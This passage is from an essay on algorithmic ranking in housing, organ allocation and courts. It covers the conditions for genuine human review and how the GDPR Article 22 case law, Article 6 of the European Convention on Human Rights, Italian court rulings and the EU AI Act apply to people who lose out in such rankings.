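This condition is harder to meet in allocation. A doctor who reviews one patient's score can confirm that the blood tests are right, but she can't tell whether that patient should rank above the next one without seeing both files. Reviewing the ranking means comparing many patients, which is usually more sensible to do when someone proposes a change to the formula than when a liver arrives at two in the morning.

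A reviewer who disagrees with a result must be able to change it, which Weber's official could not do for Nadia. The hotline staff sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to override a high score, yet they still resisted the faulty ones. Making overrides somewhat harder therefore seems tolerable, and it may discourage the careless ones that Angelova and colleagues found among judges.

Finally, the reviewer must not suffer for using that power. Suppose an agency reprimands an official for overriding a draft that turns out to be right, but not for approving one that turns out to be wrong. Even if she is 80% sure that a draft is wrong, approving it is safer for her. Daily file targets also encourage approval, because agreeing takes a minute and disagreeing means writing out the reasons. An agency that wants honest review has to treat both kinds of mistake alike and allow extra time for disagreement.

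An agency can check whether these conditions hold by putting some files with known errors into a reviewer's queue and counting how many she catches. How often she disagrees with the machine won't show this, because a reviewer who changes one decision in 200 may not be paying attention, or the system may be very good. If she catches two errors out of 20, the agency learns that its safeguard doesn't work before a claimant has to find out. It can then give her more time and fewer files, which will use up some of the money the software was meant to save. An agency that can't afford that should admit that nobody reviews the decisions and answer for them itself, instead of having an official sign them.

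## What the law requires: a human decision, reasons and a way to challenge

An agency whose reviewers don't really review may be breaking the law as well as misleading the people it turns down. European law gives a losing claimant some right to have a person make the decision, to be given reasons and to challenge the result. But much of that law deals with one person facing one organisation, such as a borrower and a lender, and it works less well for someone who lost because another person was given priority.

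### Must a tribunal be human?

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone the right to a fair hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law" when their civil rights or a criminal charge against them must be decided. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, also requires the tribunal to be competent. Neither article states that the judge must be human, presumably because the drafters had no other kind of judge to consider.

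Satterthwaite (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, concludes that a right to such a tribunal is a right to a human judge. Margaret Satterthwaite is the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, an independent expert whose reports don't bind governments, and she presents this as her own view. Her worries about AI in courts add up to an argument like this:

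1. The right to a competent, independent and impartial tribunal has no exceptions.
2. A tribunal is independent only if nobody improperly influences its decisions, directly or indirectly.
3. Whoever designs, trains or supplies a model influences every decision it makes, and that will usually be a government or a company.
4. Trade secrets and the opacity of models stop outsiders from finding out what that influence was.
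5. So a model can't be an independent tribunal.

The third premise is the weak one, because governments also appoint and pay human judges. Judges are independent because protections such as secure tenure stop a government from using those powers to influence a case. Lawmakers could try to protect a model in similar ways, for example by putting judges in charge of it and publishing its training data. Satterthwaite recommends something close to this for tools that assist judges. The argument therefore counts against models that a company controls and keeps secret, but it doesn't show that no machine could be a tribunal.

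Some of the judges she consulted gave a different reason, that only a human verdict respects a defendant's dignity. That is a moral argument, and a lawyer has to connect it to the words of a treaty. One possible connection is *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), in which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg held that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen on merit, which includes moral integrity as well as technical competence. A program might be competent, but it is hard to see what moral integrity would mean for a program. However, the case concerned irregular appointments to an Icelandic court and did not consider automated decisions.

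The contrary view is that anything that performs the function of a tribunal counts as one. In *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988), the same court described that function as deciding matters by rules of law after proceedings conducted in a prescribed manner. A legislature could set up a program to do this, and the program would have no career interests or personal ties to the parties. Vos doubts that an AI could ever satisfy Article 6, but acknowledges that some lawyers disagree. He also asks whether a new law allowing machine judges would have to keep a final appeal to a human judge.

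When an official makes the decision, a later hearing in court can be enough to satisfy Article 6. In *Fazia Ali v. the United Kingdom* (2015), a homeless woman turned down a flat, and Birmingham City Council decided that it owed her nothing more. She said she had never received the letter that explained the consequences of refusing. A council employee reviewed the case and didn't believe her. The Strasbourg judges accepted that Article 6 applied and that the employee was not independent. They still found no violation because she could appeal to a court on points of law, even though that court couldn't decide afresh whether she had received the letter.

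Courts must meet a stricter standard. In *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984), one of the judges at a criminal trial had earlier investigated the defendant, and an appeal that left the judgment standing did not cure the fault. A litigant can therefore argue that her first judge must be human. Someone on a housing list has a much weaker argument, since Article 6 seems to entitle her only to a court that can check the ranking afterwards. It isn't even clear that a patient has a "civil right" to a particular liver.

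It is probably safer to predict that judges would read the text as requiring a human to decide court cases, though the wording alone doesn't settle it. Some courts already require this in their own rules. China's Supreme People's Court issued opinions in December 2022 that bar AI from deciding a case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances, and allow its output to serve only as a reference. In India, the High Court of Kerala adopted a policy for its district courts in July 2025 that forbids judges to use AI tools to reach any finding, order or judgment.

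Such a rule protects litigants only if judges are free to disagree with the machine. Satterthwaite describes Chinese courts where AI tools monitor judges' decisions and give judges an incentive to conform to the model's output. A judge who signs a ruling under that pressure satisfies the 2022 rule, but the litigant gets little protection from it. She also reports that some countries have begun using or considering automated decisions, under a judge's supervision, for high-volume disputes such as complaints by air passengers. In her view, even people with small claims shouldn't have to give up human adjudication, because a small sum can matter a great deal to a poor person.

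### When a score counts as the decision

Outside the courtroom, the EU's most direct protection is Article 22 of its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented to it.

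An organisation could try to avoid this rule by buying the score from someone else. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerned a woman known as OQ who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

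The judges saw that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, she would have nobody to ask, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to explain it. They held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the score plays "a determining role" in whether someone gets credit. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

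This result depended on a finding of fact, as the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The German court had found that when a bank received an insufficient score, it refused the loan in almost all cases. Two housing offices might use the same program to rank applicants, but officials in the first might give 995 of 1,000 flats to the household at the top of the list, while officials in the second give 700. The program's ranking is probably the decision in the first office and probably not in the second, though the CJEU set no percentage. An applicant can hardly know which kind of office has turned her down, so she would need the office to publish the figure.

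An office might also try to avoid the requirement for a human decision by having someone approve each automated result. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines revised in 2018, which require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The test is sensible, but it leaves out the time and independent information that a reviewer also needs.

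The ruling should help people who are low in a queue. The case concerned a loan, but the judges read "decision" broadly enough to include a probability, and they looked at how that probability affected the person. By the same reasoning, if ranking a family 200,000th means in practice that it gets no help, the ranking should count as a decision, even though the program hasn't formally refused the family anything.

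Public bodies will usually rely on the exception for decisions that a law authorises. The CJEU held that such a law must require suitable statistical methods and steps to reduce errors and prevent discrimination, and must at least give people the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and challenge the decision. Legislators can therefore let a program rank everybody first, as long as a person can intervene afterwards. If the program uses health data or other sensitive information, the decision also requires explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

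In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 to list the situations in which fully automated decisions are allowed. The amendment would also make clear that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. If EU legislators adopt it in that form, lenders would benefit more than housing offices, which rarely rely on the contract exception.

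### Allowed unless forbidden

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with looser rules, in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it. Organisations may generally make such decisions if they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

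The difference matters most for private companies. Suppose a landlord uses a program to reject applicants based on their income and past rent payments. In the EU, his use of the program must fall under one of the three exceptions. In the UK, he can usually rely on his legitimate interest in finding a tenant who pays, so the applicant's protection begins only after the refusal and depends on her using it.

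The UK kept stricter conditions for automated decisions that use sensitive data. A housing list that gives points for illness uses health data, so the council needs the applicants' explicit consent or a legal basis that serves a substantial public interest. The UK's looser general rules therefore change less for people whose claims rest on medical need.

### An explanation she can use

The right to contest a decision is little use to someone who doesn't know how the organisation reached it. That can be hard to find out, as the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) shows. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had found that she couldn't afford it. When she asked the assessor for its reasoning, she learned that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received even suggested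 that her credit was very good.

An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had broken the law, but the city authority that should have enforced the ruling decided the company had told her enough. CK went back to court. A court-appointed expert thought she should get her data, the formula, the value she was given for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. The expert also thought she should get a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the explanation.

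The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The person must be able to understand the explanation, so a complicated formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough. The Austrian judges could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the authority or the court, which decides how much the claimant may see. Austria couldn't keep a general rule that put trade secrets first.

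This is a good standard for a credit check, where one person's result doesn't depend on anyone else's. It is harder to apply to a queue. Suppose an applicant has 62 points and loses a flat to a family with 68. The housing office tells her that she would have had 72 without a past refusal. She can tell that she lost the flat because of the refusal only if she also knows the family's score, which is information about somebody else. Telling her the winning score without the family's name would usually be a fair compromise. To find out whether the office scored the family correctly, she would need much more information, and a judge may have to look at the family's file on her behalf.

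Such an explanation also doesn't tell her why the refusal should count at all.

### Teachers hundreds of kilometres from home

Italian judges went further in two cases in which people competed for the same posts. In 2015 Italy authorised a national plan to hire schoolteachers. Each applicant listed her preferred provinces and types of post, and a computer program assigned the posts in phases. In phase B, it assigned a group of upper-secondary teachers to lower-secondary schools, subjects they had never taught and provinces far from home. A few weeks later, in phase C, lower-ranked teachers got the subjects and provinces they had asked for.

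Nobody explained how this had happened. The program may have done what its designers intended. Phase B filled existing vacancies and phase C filled additional posts, so the higher-ranked teachers may have had their turn before the posts they wanted became available. If so, the order of the phases let lower-ranked teachers get those posts even though each phase followed the ranking, and checking individual files would not have revealed a mistake.

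Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, decided for the teachers in *Sentenza 8 aprile 2019, n. 2270* (2019). The judges thought the state should encourage automation for large, standardised tasks without discretion, because it saves time and excludes an official's carelessness or malice. But they treated the program's rule as an ordinary administrative rule that people had made and written in mathematics. The ministry therefore had to make the rule knowable in every respect, including who wrote it, how they developed it, which priorities it contained and which data it used. It also had to translate the formula into a legal rule that citizens and judges could understand.

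The court also required judges to examine whether the rule was reasonable and whether the program had applied it correctly. A claimant can then argue that a criterion shouldn't count, an objection that explaining her score does not address.

The second case, the Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), concerned teacher transfers in 2016. The program had sent teachers to distant provinces although posts were free in the ones they had chosen. The ministry argued that the algorithm merely put its instructions into mathematical form, but the judges replied that the ministry had assumed this without proving it. Nobody could understand how the program had assigned the posts, and the judges held the procedure invalid on that ground alone. In the April case there had also been signs that the results broke the hiring law. The judges rejected commercial secrecy as an excuse,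 since a firm that supplies a tool for exercising public power accepts the transparency that such power requires.

They drew three principles from EU law:

- People have a right to know that an automated process concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic.
- An algorithm may not be the only basis for a decision that seriously affects someone, so a person must be able to check it and confirm or reject the result.
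- The algorithm must not discriminate, and whoever runs it must correct data that would make it do so.

The second principle requires an official who can overrule the program. This is in tension with the court's praise for automation if the advantage of a program is that no careless official can interfere. The two are compatible if officials leave the routine ranking alone but investigate results that look wrong, and if the public body is responsible for every result. The judges required that body to be able to verify the results but didn't explain how anyone would do that for thousands of placements.

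*Considerazioni sul procedimento di reclutamento algoritmico*, a later Italian commentary, takes transparency to mean measures that let people understand the legal reasoning behind an automated decision, so publishing the source code would not be enough. This reading agrees with the CJEU's view that a bare formula explains nothing to most people.

After an interim order in 2017, the ministry found the teachers in the first case suitable posts near home. Because these posts were available, the court could confirm them, and the teachers kept them. If two teachers had been competing for one post, the court would have had to either leave the winner in place or take the job from somebody who had done nothing wrong.

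### Duties under the EU's AI Act

Claimants can use the rights described so far only after something has happened to them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also regulates systems before anyone uses them, and sets the strictest requirements for those it classes as high-risk. Several of these systems make or support decisions between people.

| System | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A tool that helps a court research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case | High-risk |
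| A similar tool in arbitration or other dispute resolution | High-risk if the outcome has legal effects for the parties |
| A tool that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services | High-risk; the recitals mention housing assistance |
| A tool that ranks emergency calls or triages emergency patients | High-risk |
| A program that ranks patients for organs | Not named in the list; the entry on healthcare services may cover some |
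| A fixed formula whose rules people wrote in full | Probably not an "AI system" at all |

The last row means that a council could avoid the Act by replacing a learned model with a simple points table. The applicant would then have to rely on the GDPR and national law.

Builders of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the output, and they need to remain aware of automation bias. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Public bodies must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. As Vos notes, the Act doesn't ban machines from advising judges. According to its recitals, AI may support a judge's decision but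 should not replace it.

Article 86 may be the most useful provision for people who lose. It lets someone seriously affected by a decision ask the organisation to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The GDPR's equivalent clearly applies only when the decision is solely automated, so an office that involves its staff more may owe the applicant less of an explanation. Article 86 covers decisions made on the basis of a system's output, including those a person signed.

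A claimant will have to wait for most of these protections. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties for these systems until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review (July 2026). The delay was mainly aimed at other provisions, but Article 86 depends on the classification of high-risk systems, so a claimant who invoked it today would probably face the objection that the classification doesn't yet apply. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

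### What Nadia could obtain

Suppose Nadia lives in the EU. She refused a flat on the landing where her son was killed, and the refusal put her near the bottom of the council's list. Another family gets the next flat. Officials at her council follow the model's ranking almost every time.

Her best argument is that the ranking is itself an automated decision. The council would then need a law that authorises it and, because the form asks about her health, serves a substantial public interest. Without such a law, the ranking is unlawful, and she can complain to the data protection authority or go to court. Even if one exists, she can still insist that a person hear about the landing and have the power to change her place on the list.

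She could also get her own data and have any errors corrected. The council would have to explain in plain words that the model counted her refusal against her, and it couldn't just send her the model or cite the supplier's trade secrets instead. In Italy she could then ask a judge whether it is reasonable to treat every refusal the same way. If the council broke the GDPR and she suffered as a result, for instance by having to pay for temporary lodgings, she could claim compensation.

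Nadia probably couldn't get the flat. The other family has moved in, and none of these rules requires the council to evict them because it ranked her wrongly. She couldn't read their file, so a judge might have to check for her whether their claim was stronger. She also couldn't insist that a person do the initial ranking if the law lets a program do it and provides the safeguards. And if the council showed that its officials often departed from the ranking for good reasons, she would lose her argument under Article 22 and have to rely on national rules about reasons and appeals, at least until the AI Act's duties apply.

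Nadia could need years to enforce even the rights she has. OQ complained about SCHUFA in October 2018, and the EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023. The case then went back to the German court. CK won a final judgment in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it in 2025. Nadia needs somewhere to live this winter, so an official who can hear her next week would help her more than a favourable ruling in five years.
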